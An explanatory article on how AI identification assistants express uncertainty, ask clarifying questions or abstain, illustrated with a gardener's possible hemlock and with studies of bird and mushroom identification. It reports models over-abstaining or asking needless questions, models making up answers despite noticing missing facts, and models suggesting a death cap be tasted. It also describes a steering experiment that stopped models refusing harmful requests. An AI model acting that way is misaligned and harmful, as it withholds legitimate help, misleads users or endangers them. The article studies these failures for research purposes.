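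An assistant with the same cut-offs would give the gardener several names at first. If she then reported no bracts, it could name cow parsley alone, as it would under a simple threshold of 0.7. That reply would leave out hemlock even though hemlock had become more likely.

### The plant missing from the list

The guaranteed list has a similar problem. With a cut-off of 0.25, the gardener's list contains cow parsley and wild carrot, which together have a probability of 90%. Of 1,000 gardeners with plants in these proportions, 900 would find their plant on the list, but the other 100 would all have hemlock.

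The list meets its 90% target but is wrong every time the plant is dangerous. A gardener who sees two harmless names and "90% guaranteed" will probably conclude that her plant is safe. A 95% target might add hemlock to the list but could still leave out a rarer, more poisonous plant.

One solution is to calculate a separate cut-off for hemlock from held-out hemlocks alone. The assistant then lists hemlock whenever its probability reaches that cut-off, however common the other candidates are. To promise that 95% of gardeners with hemlock will see it on their list, the developer needs at least 19 held-out hemlocks, because with fewer, even the lowest probability among them is too high a cut-off to guarantee 95%. A 99% promise requires at least 99. The drawback is that more people with cow parsley will see hemlock, which is poisonous, on their list.

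If the probabilities are well calibrated, the developer can use the losses instead and list every hazardous plant whose probability is above the boundary of about 5%. Hemlock, at 10%, would then always appear on this gardener's list. A list ordered by probability would still put hemlock last, so the assistant should also mark it as poisonous.

### Photographs that can't settle the species

All these methods depend on the model being less confident when the evidence is poorer. Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues (2026), in *RealBirdID*, tested this on bird photographs. They collected 3,253 photographs from iNaturalist that users had been unable to identify to species, along with the reasons users gave, such as a poor picture, a partly hidden bird, or species that differ only in their calls. For comparison, they collected 31,885 photographs that users had identified as species from the same genera.

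The researchers then checked how well each model's uncertainty separated the unanswerable photographs from the answerable ones. On their scale, 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than chance. The 16 models scored between 39.2 and 53.2, and only one scored above 50.

Most models were slightly more confident about the photographs that nobody could identify, possibly because those photographs showed more familiar birds. Only 61 genera accounted for 85% of them. GPT-5 also named the genus correctly more often on the unanswerable photographs (58.6%) than on the answerable ones (45.6%).

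An assistant can be right much more often if it gives a broader class. On the answerable photographs, GPT-5 named the right species 10.4% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 12.7%, but both were right about the genus roughly four times as often. An assistant that always stopped at the genus would still have been wrong about half the time, so it would need a threshold at that level too.

Location helped the models identify birds but didn't help them recognise when they couldn't. When the researchers limited the candidates to species likely to occur where the photograph was taken, the average combined score for accuracy and detail rose from 57 to 88 out of 100. The average score for separating the two kinds of photograph rose only from 45.8 to 47.7, and it fell for the models that could hold a conversation.

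Lawrence and colleagues also counted how often four open conversational models declined to name a species when the photograph was unanswerable. The rate depended heavily on the wording of the request. InternVL3's rate ranged from about 3% to 23% across 15 wordings with the same meaning. Telling Qwen2.5-VL to refuse if it was unsure raised its average from 15% to 67%. Gemma 3 hardly ever declined, whatever the wording. These rates cover only the unanswerable photographs, so they don't show how many correct answers the instruction to refuse if unsure would suppress.

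The models that did decline often gave the wrong reason. Their explanations tended to cite picture quality even when the problem was the angle, and almost never mentioned that the bird's call was needed. A wrong reason leads people to look for the wrong evidence. If two species differ only in their calls, for example, a sharper photograph won't help a birdwatcher tell them apart.

### Newer models and poisonous mushrooms

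The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. In September 2026 the software company Quesma tested newer ones on 1,040 photographs of 55 kinds of mushroom, some edible and some poisonous. It told the models to reply only with the Latin names of the five most likely species, which did not allow them to express doubt or give a warning.

Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash were the most accurate, but they still mistook about 12% of the poisonous mushrooms for edible ones. Qwen3.8 27B mistook over a third. The fool's funnel, a deadly white mushroom that grows in grass, was especially difficult. Across the models, 30% of first guesses of it were right and 49% named edible species.

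In a second test, Quesma asked nine models an ordinary question about 360 photographs of 19 poisonous species and let them reply freely. The guesses were no better than in the first test, and GPT-6 Astra's share of correct names fell from 54% to 32%. But only one of the 3,240 replies misidentified a poisonous mushroom as an edible one without any warning. In that reply, Gemini 3.8 Flash called a brown roll-rim a shiitake.

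This result differs markedly from that of *Wrong with Confidence*, in which three-quarters of wrong answers contained no hedge. Models may have learned to be cautious about mushrooms in particular, so the result may not carry over to boilers or birds. It also shows how easily a developer can remove a warning by accident, since an app that asks the model for only a name will get a name without the warning.

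Quesma also recorded how often each model asked for more evidence, such as a photograph of the underside or details of where the mushroom was growing.

| Model | Asked when its guess was right | Asked when its guess was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 71% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32% | 81% |

GPT-6 Astra was the most cautious of these four because it asked for more evidence after every wrong guess. But it also asked after most of its right guesses, so its requests give the reader little help in telling the two apart. It was only 1.1 times as likely to ask after a wrong guess as after a right one. Gemini 3.8 Flash was 2.5 times as likely, which makes its requests a better sign of a mistake, but 19% of its wrong guesses came without one.

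Some of the requests were unsafe. Quesma published several replies to a photograph of a death cap taken from above. Most of the models guessed that it was a brittlegill, a group that includes edible species. More than one suggested narrowing down the species by tasting a tiny piece and spitting it out, while also warning against eating the mushroom. Like crushing a hemlock leaf, that check is dangerous if the less likely candidate is correct.

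A much better reply, about a fool's funnel, put the right species first and named two edible lookalikes. It explained how smell, gill spacing and spore colour could help tell the three species apart, and advised treating the mushrooms as poisonous. Quesma chose these examples by hand, so they don't show how common either kind of reply is.

### What readers understand by "probably" and "10%"

People can interpret the same expression of doubt very differently. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). His office had reported that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

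"Probably" has the same weakness. An assistant could reasonably say it when the probability of cow parsley is 0.6 or 0.95, although the gardener should act differently in the two cases. It also describes only the leading candidate, so a gardener told "probably cow parsley" or "60% cow parsley" can't tell whether the alternative is another harmless plant or a poisonous one.

Numbers are more precise, but people may not know what they refer to. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), asked people in five cities what that forecast meant. The standard meaning is that it rains on three in ten days with a forecast like this. New York was the only city where most people chose it. Others thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area.

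The gardener could similarly misread "10% hemlock", perhaps as a measure of how poisonous the plant is or how closely it resembles hemlock. "About one in ten plants that fit your description is hemlock" is longer but makes clear what is being counted. Neither Kent nor Gigerenzer's team studied plant identification, so a developer should test the wording on gardeners.

An assistant should give a number only if somebody has checked its calibration on similar cases. Otherwise the figure looks like a measurement when it may be little better than a guess. Without a reliable number, the assistant can still name the dangerous candidate and explain how to check for it.

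### What a warning can and cannot do

Many identification apps don't show how uncertain a result is. *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* reports on a 2026 test, published in *npj Science of Food*, of 12 tools on more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species. The best tool was wrong almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten. One result identified a mushroom as an apple. The apps calculate a ranked list of probabilities but show only one name, so the user can't tell a near-certain identification from one that narrowly outranked a poisonous species.

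The problem is older than the current chatbots. In *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (2023), Australian researchers reported more poisonings after apps had misidentified poisonous mushrooms as edible. They tested three apps on photographs of 78 specimens, and each recognised only 30% to 44% of the poisonous ones.

A warning may not be enough. In June 2026 a man in China suffered acute kidney failure after eating a poisonous mushroom he had used the chatbot Doubao to identify. The OECD's *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China* records that Doubao misidentified the mushroom but also gave explicit warnings. That record is a short AI-generated summary and doesn't quote the reply.

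*用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU……AI为啥会掉链子？* (2026), an article on the Beijing news site 千龙网, describes a similar case. A man in Zhejiang province cooked wild mushrooms after an AI tool told him they were not poisonous, and ended up in intensive care with kidney failure. This may be the same incident, although the article doesn't mention a warning. Both accounts could be true if the reply named an edible mushroom and then advised against eating it, since a hungry person may remember the name and ignore the advice.

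The same article describes a woman in Hong Kong who found an unfamiliar crab in her family's cooked seafood. An AI tool identified it as a highly poisonous species, and she threw the dish away. If the tool had been wrong, she would have lost only a meal. Acting on an uncertain "this may be poisonous" is therefore much safer than acting on an uncertain "this is edible".

Poisoning cases can't show how often warnings fail, because people who read a warning and leave the mushroom alone don't go to hospital. They also can't show how many poisonings AI has caused. Yang (2026) reports in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning* that French specialists suspect AI contributed to a jump in cases that autumn, but people also misidentify mushrooms without AI. To measure a warning's effect, researchers would need to show people the same identification with and without the warning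 and compare their decisions.

A warning has to come before the meal because the person may not discover the mistake until much later. Dimitrova, Cherneva and colleagues (2026), in *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, report that symptoms of death cap poisoning usually begin eight to ten hours after the meal, and occasionally more than a day after it. The vomiting and diarrhoea then ease, and the patient seems to recover while the damage to the liver and kidneys gets worse.

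### Two replies to the gardener

A useful reply names the leading candidate, the rival that matters, the feature that would separate them, and what to do in the meantime. The following reply to the gardener's first message gives only the leading candidate:

> This is probably cow parsley (*Anthriscus sylvestris*), a common wild plant with clusters of small white flowers. Identification from a description is never completely certain, so an expert could help if you are unsure.

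The reply names the most likely plant and expresses some doubt, but it could still badly mislead the gardener. The same caution would apply to a daisy, so it gives her no reason to think this plant might be dangerous. "If you are unsure" leaves her to judge the identification, although she asked because she couldn't. The reply also doesn't include anything she could check.

A better reply would be:

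> It could be poison hemlock, so it's safest not to touch it and to keep children and pets away until we know more. Cow parsley is more likely and is harmless, but about one in ten plants that fit your description is hemlock. The stem can help tell them apart. Without touching the plant, could you describe the stem's colour and surface, or send a close-up photograph?

This reply begins with the precaution and asks about the stem without suggesting an answer. It leaves out wild carrot, even though it is three times as likely as hemlock, because confusing wild carrot with cow parsley wouldn't change what she should do. A real assistant would need evidence for the "one in ten" figure.

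If she reports a stem without blotches, the probability of hemlock falls to about 1.2%. The assistant can then give a more specific answer, but it should say what the answer is good for:

> That makes hemlock unlikely. It is probably cow parsley, or possibly wild carrot, and you can clear it wearing gloves. It isn't safe to eat or feed to animals, because I can't rule out hemlock from this description.

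Given the losses in the example, a remaining risk of 1.2% is low enough to clear the plant. Eating hemlock is far more dangerous than handling it, so the same risk is too high to call the plant safe to eat.

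## How language models behave, and what training changes

When someone asks a chatbot to identify a plant, the language model usually writes its reply without a planner or threshold rule. Its training largely determines whether it answers, asks a question or admits that it can't tell.

### Noticing a gap and asking about it

A model may answer too soon because it fails to detect that information is missing, or because it detects this and answers anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* distinguished these causes using 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset whose annotators marked the questions that have several meanings. It had ten models answer each question and, in a separate prompt, judge whether the question was ambiguous.

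Most models correctly judged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions to be ambiguous. When the task was to answer the questions, they gave an answer more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on only about 5% of ambiguous questions.

Those figures make the models look better at recognising ambiguity than they were, because several models also called more than half of the unambiguous questions ambiguous. A model that calls most questions ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous ones even if it cannot tell the two kinds apart.

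Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages raised their accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55% on average, but made them ask even fewer questions. An assistant that looks things up before replying may have the same problem, since it can't learn what the stem of the gardener's plant looks like from a web page about cow parsley.

These were mostly models from 2023 and 2024, and the questions were ambiguous because of their wording, not because facts were missing. Models of that period asked for clarification more often when the questions were about images. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested models on clear and ambiguous questions about images. GPT-4o asked for clarification on 44% of the ambiguous questions, but 29% of its requests were about questions that were clear.

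Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied longer conversations in *ClarifyMT-Bench*. They continued each of 1,020 unclear requests with six types of simulated user, making 6,120 dialogues. One type answers precisely, one refuses to answer, and the other four each give one kind of unhelpful reply: vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong. The model is supposed to answer after a precise reply or a refusal, and should generally ask again after the other four. The ten models tended to answer too soon, and they did worse as the conversations got longer.

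The benchmark detects hasty answers better than excessive questions, because four of the six user types call for another question. It also allows only asking and answering, so if the gardener refused to look at the stem, it would count answering as correct, even though giving a warning or naming a broader class would be safer.

### Questions that lack the necessary facts

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, including over 35,000 that have no definite answer. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. The researchers made mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. They counted any reply that avoided a definite answer as abstaining, even a request for the missing fact, so their results don't separate asking from abstaining.

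On one set of famously unknowable questions, the 20 models abstained almost every time they should have, but some almost never did so on a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size made little difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average.

Extra training in reasoning made models worse at abstaining. When they should have abstained, two reasoning models did so 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from. When the researchers let one of them reason for longer, it got more of the answerable problems right, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, who developed REVOIR, also found that more reasoning effort led to fewer clarifying questions.

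Models often identify missing information in their reasoning but answer anyway. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, describe a question about the price of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate falls to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the question doesn't give the earlier rate. Models often identify the gap within a few sentences, then assume a rate and calculate an exact price. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made up an answer more than 40% of the time even after explicitly identifying a missing fact. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same pattern in other reasoning models.

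### Where newer models stand

The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2025 or earlier. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions about findings from Arctic research. Each question had two versions, both with four answers and the option to abstain. One version included the right answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. Each model answered both versions three times.

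When the right answer was available, abstention rates ranged from zero for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained in 0.2% of its replies, the two Gemini models in about 6%, and the three Claude models in 36% to 48.5%.

Wilcox and colleagues call these false abstentions, but many may have been sensible, because the models could not consult the research papers and a model that doesn't know the answer is right to abstain. Astra's overall score implies that about nine in ten of the answers it gave on this version were correct.

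Removing the right answer should have made a model abstain on every question whose answer it had known, but abstention rose by only five percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8). Even Astra chose a wrong answer about a quarter of the time. Lawrence and colleagues found a similar weakness in older models using bird photographs.

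Models in general used to abstain rarely, but some now abstain very often. They are still poor at changing their behaviour when the evidence changes. Models also respond differently to the same evidence, as the three in Yang and Wu's study did with synthetic patients. A developer who replaces one model with another may therefore turn a hasty assistant into an overcautious one.

### Why models answer too readily

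After a language model learns to predict text, its developer usually trains it further in stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns to imitate example conversations. In *preference training*, it learns from pairs of replies in which a person or another model has marked the better one. In *reinforcement learning*, it generates many replies and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a high reward, such as correct solutions to math problems.

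One proposed cause is preference training. A rater who sees only the next reply may prefer "That is cow parsley" to a question about the stem, because the answer looks finished. The benefit of the question appears only later in the conversation. *Knowing but Not Showing* suggests that such rewards teach models to hide their doubts, but its experiments didn't test this.

Kirichenko and colleagues came closer to a test by examining Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developer released a copy after each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training both improved abstention on most kinds of question. But abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply during fine-tuning, before preference training began. The researchers suspect that the example conversations contained too few such questions.

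For cases like the gardener's, that suggests the examples are a more likely cause than the raters. But the result comes from one family of models, and a language model supplied most of Tülu's preferences, so it is weak evidence about human raters.

A second explanation is that tests reward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues point out that most leading benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess can raise a model's score but can't lower it. The gardener's assistant has an expected score of 0.6 if it says "cow parsley" and 0 if it admits that it can't tell.

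"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes announcing a confidence target, t, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 75%, a mistake loses three points. If "cow parsley" has a 60% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining, which scores zero, is better. This scoring follows Chow's rule, because answering has a positive expected score only when the probability of being right is above t.

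The arithmetic is certain, but it doesn't prove that benchmarks made the models guess. The best evidence for that comes from training with a similar score. Tülu 3 got worse at abstaining when reinforcement learning began to reward answers that a program could check. Reasoning models, which get a lot of this training, abstained less than the models they were built from. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the scoring rule, because the training problems changed too.

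### Training a model to ask

If the trouble is that nobody sees what a question leads to, the developer can simulate what happens next. Pranav M R and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Zhang, Knox and Choi, that works roughly like this:

1. Take an ambiguous request and list what the person might mean.
2. For each possible clarifying question, simulate a reply from a user with each of those meanings.
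3. Let the model answer after the reply, and check whether the answer suits that user.
4. Mark the question that led to the best answers as the preferred one, and train the model on these preferences.

Jian and colleagues trained LLaVA, an open model that interprets images, on simpler preferences. They ranked a clarifying question above a direct answer when the user's question was ambiguous and below it when the question was clear, which taught the model not to ask needlessly. After training, the larger version asked for clarification on 54% of the ambiguous questions, and 94% of its requests were justified.

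The trained model's score for correct answers to ambiguous questions rose from 31.9 to 37.9 out of 100. When the researchers made it answer without asking anything first, it scored only 31.6, so the improvement came from its exchange with the simulated user. That user could only say "yes" or "no", which made the replies easy to interpret.

#### Rewarding questions about listed facts

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, used reinforcement learning with a *rubric*, a list of the facts missing from each request. They took complete exam questions, had a language model remove or blur important details, and stored those details as the rubric. A larger model then played the user, revealed only what the trained model asked for, and gave these rewards:

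| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing facts | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them in one message | 1 |
| Gives the right answer on the last turn | 1 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2 |

Training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 33% to 62% on a test of 400 incomplete questions with up to three turns each. The share of final answers that the model gave after obtaining every missing fact rose from 21% to 68%. It asked another question after it had all the facts in only 3% of cases.

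After the same training, the model asked a question on 94% of the vague tasks in another benchmark, IN3, up from 65%. But it replied directly to only 62.5% of the clear tasks, down from 100%. The reported rates for clear tasks are all multiples of one-eighth, so there may have been only eight such tasks, and the size of this side effect is very uncertain.

The rewards make this kind of side effect likely. Every training request had something wrong with it, and any answer before the last turn lost two points, so the model never learned when to answer immediately. A second version, trained on requests that contained false claims, asked unnecessary questions in 46% of the conversations about such claims. The rewards also favour asking for everything in one message, however long it takes the person to answer.

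Asking better questions may not account for all of the improvement in accuracy, because the trained model also got 94% of medical exam questions right, up from 65%, when no information was missing.

#### Training within a limit on effort

Pranav M R and colleagues, whose assistant helped people describe photographs, made patience part of the training. They started with detailed descriptions of images and split each one into separate details, with a weight for how much each detail mattered. They hid some of the details and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The model questioned a simulated user who knew the full description but was told to answer only what it asked. Its reward was:

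Recovered share = total weight of the hidden details recovered ÷ total weight of all the hidden details

If the model recovers the subject of the picture, weighted 0.8, but misses the colour of a cup, weighted 0.2, it earns 0.8. Some simulated users stopped answering after a while, and the model didn't know when they would, so it had a reason to ask the most valuable question first.

The training, which the team published in October 2026, also helped the real people in the study described earlier, so the evidence for it doesn't come only from simulation. To adapt the method to plants, a developer would need complete records of specimens and would have to weight each feature by its effect on the advice, so that purple blotches count for more than bracts. The developer would also need to include simulated gardeners who can't tell what they are looking at, because people describing a photograph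 in front of them nearly always can.

### Training a model to abstain

Li and Gu changed how often a model abstains by training it on one problem, the payphone question:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to the problem without special instructions.
2. An unchanged copy of the same model gets a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it isn't. For each point in those solutions, it calculates how likely it would be to write each possible next token.
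3. Training moves the first model's probabilities closer to those of the instructed copy.
4. The process repeats ten times, with new solutions each time.

Nobody tells the model that the payphone question lacks a fact, but the model learns to behave as if it had been given the instruction. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B on 744 other problems in mathematics, history and science.

| | Answerable problems solved | Unanswerable problems on which it abstained | Answerable problems on which it abstained |
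|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Instruction added, no training | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 90.0% | 76.7% | 0.9% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% |

If every failure is equally bad, this training is worthwhile when more than about one request in 12 is unanswerable. But the instruction alone produces much of the improvement, so the training is better than the instruction only when more than about one in five is unanswerable.

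The choice of problem matters. When the researchers restored the missing rate and trained on the complete question, the model's overall accuracy barely changed. Four other unanswerable problems worked nearly as well as the payphone question, and two had no effect. A developer who picks one example at random may therefore see no improvement.

Abstaining is also a poor outcome if the person could easily supply the missing fact. Someone with a question about a phone call may know the rate, so it would be better to ask for it. *Abstain-R1* (2026) takes a step in this direction by rewarding a small model both for abstaining and for giving a correct clarification afterwards.

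#### Better answers or better abstaining?

A model that has learned to abstain may make fewer mistakes for two reasons. It may have become better at withholding its wrong answers, or it may simply know more answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separated the two with this formula:

Error rate among answers = r ÷ c − G − D × (1 − c) ÷ c

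Here r is the original model's error rate when it answers everything, and c is coverage. G is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it made wrong, divided by the number of answers given. D is the share of withheld answers that the original model would have gotten wrong.

Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and then withholds 200 answers, 168 of which would have been wrong. It now makes 232 mistakes in 800 answers, an error rate of 29%. If training also corrects 40 more answers than it makes wrong, the error rate falls to 24%, although the model is no better at deciding when to abstain.

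The researchers applied the formula to TruthRL, a method that gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared TruthRL with simply withholding the original model's least certain answers, judging certainty by how much several answers to the same question differed in meaning. Both approaches withheld the same number of answers, and the comparison covered three models and three sets of factual questions.

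TruthRL was no better than the simpler approach at choosing which answers to withhold. On average, 84.3% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong, compared with 84.6% for the other. Its advantage came from better answers, which lowered the error rate by about five percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only to answer correctly and added a separate confidence threshold afterwards. At the same coverage, this method's average error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Its error rate was 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other kinds of abstention training. The lead over TruthRL is small, but developers can change the threshold without retraining, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining.

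Training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence less informative. To avoid this problem, the researchers trained a small separate program to predict, from the model's internal activity, whether an answer was right. The program needed retraining after the model changed. The study used only factual questions whose answers the model might or might not know, so the results may not apply to a request with a missing fact. An assistant can use a confidence threshold to decide whether to answer "cow parsley", but the threshold doesn't show that it should ask about the stem.

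#### Abstaining and refusing are linked

A model may also decline a request because answering would be harmful, which researchers call *refusal*. A developer who finds a model too hesitant might want it to abstain less without changing what it refuses.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, compared the internal activity of three open models on answerable and unanswerable questions. In each model, they found a pattern common to three kinds of unanswerable question. Adding this pattern while the model was writing made it abstain on 78% to 100% of answerable questions it had previously attempted. The pattern for refusal overlapped with it only partly. The refusal pattern made models reply that they couldn't help, whereas the abstention pattern made them dispute the question or reply that information was missing.

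But when the researchers subtracted the abstention pattern, the models stopped refusing 72% to 100% of harmful requests. Removing the part that overlapped with refusal reduced but did not eliminate this effect in two of the three models. The experiment altered the models' internal activity directly, which is cruder than training, so training may not do the same damage. Even so, a developer who makes a model abstain less should check that it still refuses harmful requests.

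### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should weigh the harm from a wrong assumption against the time it takes to ask the user a question. It should usually attempt the task, state its assumptions and say what further information would help, unless a wrong assumption would do considerable harm or the request is especially unclear.

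In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to look for the most plausible reading of a request without assuming too much about what the person really wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. During long tasks, when waiting for a reply can waste a lot of time, they should look for ways to ask a question and keep working, or make choices that are easy to reverse.

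The Model Spec is more explicit about uncertainty. It says a model should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the person does. It ranks results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The constitution asks for calibrated confidence and openness about it, and warns against needless caveats.

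Both approaches would support asking the gardener about her stem, since a wrong assumption could poison somebody. The Model Spec more strongly favours giving a provisional answer in ordinary cases. Neither document quantifies how bad a mistake is or how much trouble a question causes, so the model has to judge both.

Published rules don't show how a model will behave. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra and ChatGPT Astra come from the same company but were at opposite extremes on the Arctic questions.

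### Scoring an assistant's questions

A test that scores only the final answer favours an assistant that asks about everything. One remedy is to limit the number of questions. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) have a system rank requests by its estimate of how much clarification would help. The system may ask about only a fixed share of requests, such as the top 20%, and is scored on its accuracy across all requests.

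This rewards a system for finding only the mistakes that a question could prevent. If an assistant has never learned what hemlock looks like, asking the gardener about her plant's stem won't help. In a translation test, clarifications raised GPT-3's accuracy from 50% to 86%, but a small Llama 2 model couldn't use the same information, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 43%.

A second approach scores the questions themselves. *HiL Bench*, a set of programming and database tasks with missing information, uses a measure called Ask-F1. It combines the share of questions that were useful, P, with the share of missing facts that the assistant obtained, R:

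Ask-F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

If an assistant asks 50 questions to find four of five missing facts, P is 0.08 and R is 0.8, so it scores only 14.5%. If it found the same four facts with five questions, it would score 80%. But the measure treats every missing fact as equally important, so the gardener's bracts would count as much as her blotches.

#### Regret

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, score the whole conversation. Their benchmark, RegretBench, gives an assistant 1 point if it works out what the user meant and 0 if it doesn't. It then subtracts a charge for the length of the assistant's messages and penalties for questions that didn't help. *Regret* is how far the result falls short of that of a reference program, which plans its questions using the list of possible meanings. To allow for some requests gaining more from clarification than others, the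 researchers divide:

Normalised regret = (reference score − assistant's score) ÷ (reference score − score for answering at once)

If the reference program scores 0.9, answering immediately scores 0.3 and the assistant scores 0.6, the normalised regret is 0.5. The assistant has gained half of what good questions could have added. A value above 1 means the assistant would have scored higher by answering immediately.

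The table gives some of the results for ambiguous factual questions, with up to five turns for clarification.

| Model | Found the right meaning | Average turns spent asking | Score | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 39% | 0.0 | 0.27 | 1.02 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

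Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning about as often as GPT-4.1, but its longer conversations cancelled nearly all the benefit of asking. K2-V2 failed by almost never asking, and K2-Think V2 by asking far too much. Even the best two models gained less than half as much as the reference program.

These rankings depend on how the benchmark sets its penalties. Most of K2-Think V2's loss came from the length of its text, and the benchmark has no penalty for the user's effort. A wordy question that takes a second to answer therefore loses more points than a short one that sends the gardener behind the shed. Ta and colleagues also note that extra confirmation may be worthwhile when the stakes are high. A plant assistant would need a different penalty for each question and a larger penalty for missing hemlock.

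#### What simulated users leave out

Nearly all these tests use a simulated user, and how that user behaves affects the result. When Ta and colleagues made the user vague instead of cooperative, Qwen 3.5 Flash spent nearly twice as many turns asking, and its score fell from 0.57 to 0.43. Llama 4 Maverick still found the right meaning 77% of the time, but needed longer conversations. With only cooperative users, the two models would have ranked about equal.

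A simulated user can also make training look more successful than it is. Zhao and colleagues used the same language model to simulate the user, give the rewards and judge the final test, so the trained model could have learned to produce what that particular judge rates highly. They checked some of the final judgements with other models and found them stable, but they checked the judgements about individual questions less thoroughly.

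Simulated users usually have the missing fact, and for identification this is their most important difference from real users. Even the vague and contradictory ones are programs that have the answer and give a poor version of it, whereas a real gardener may not know it. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients did much better than real people using the same chatbots.

Developers could make simulations more realistic by measuring how often people misread or can't find each feature, and giving simulated users the same error rates. They would still need to test the finished assistant with people looking at real plants, because a simulation can't show how many of them will make the effort to get the information the assistant asks for.
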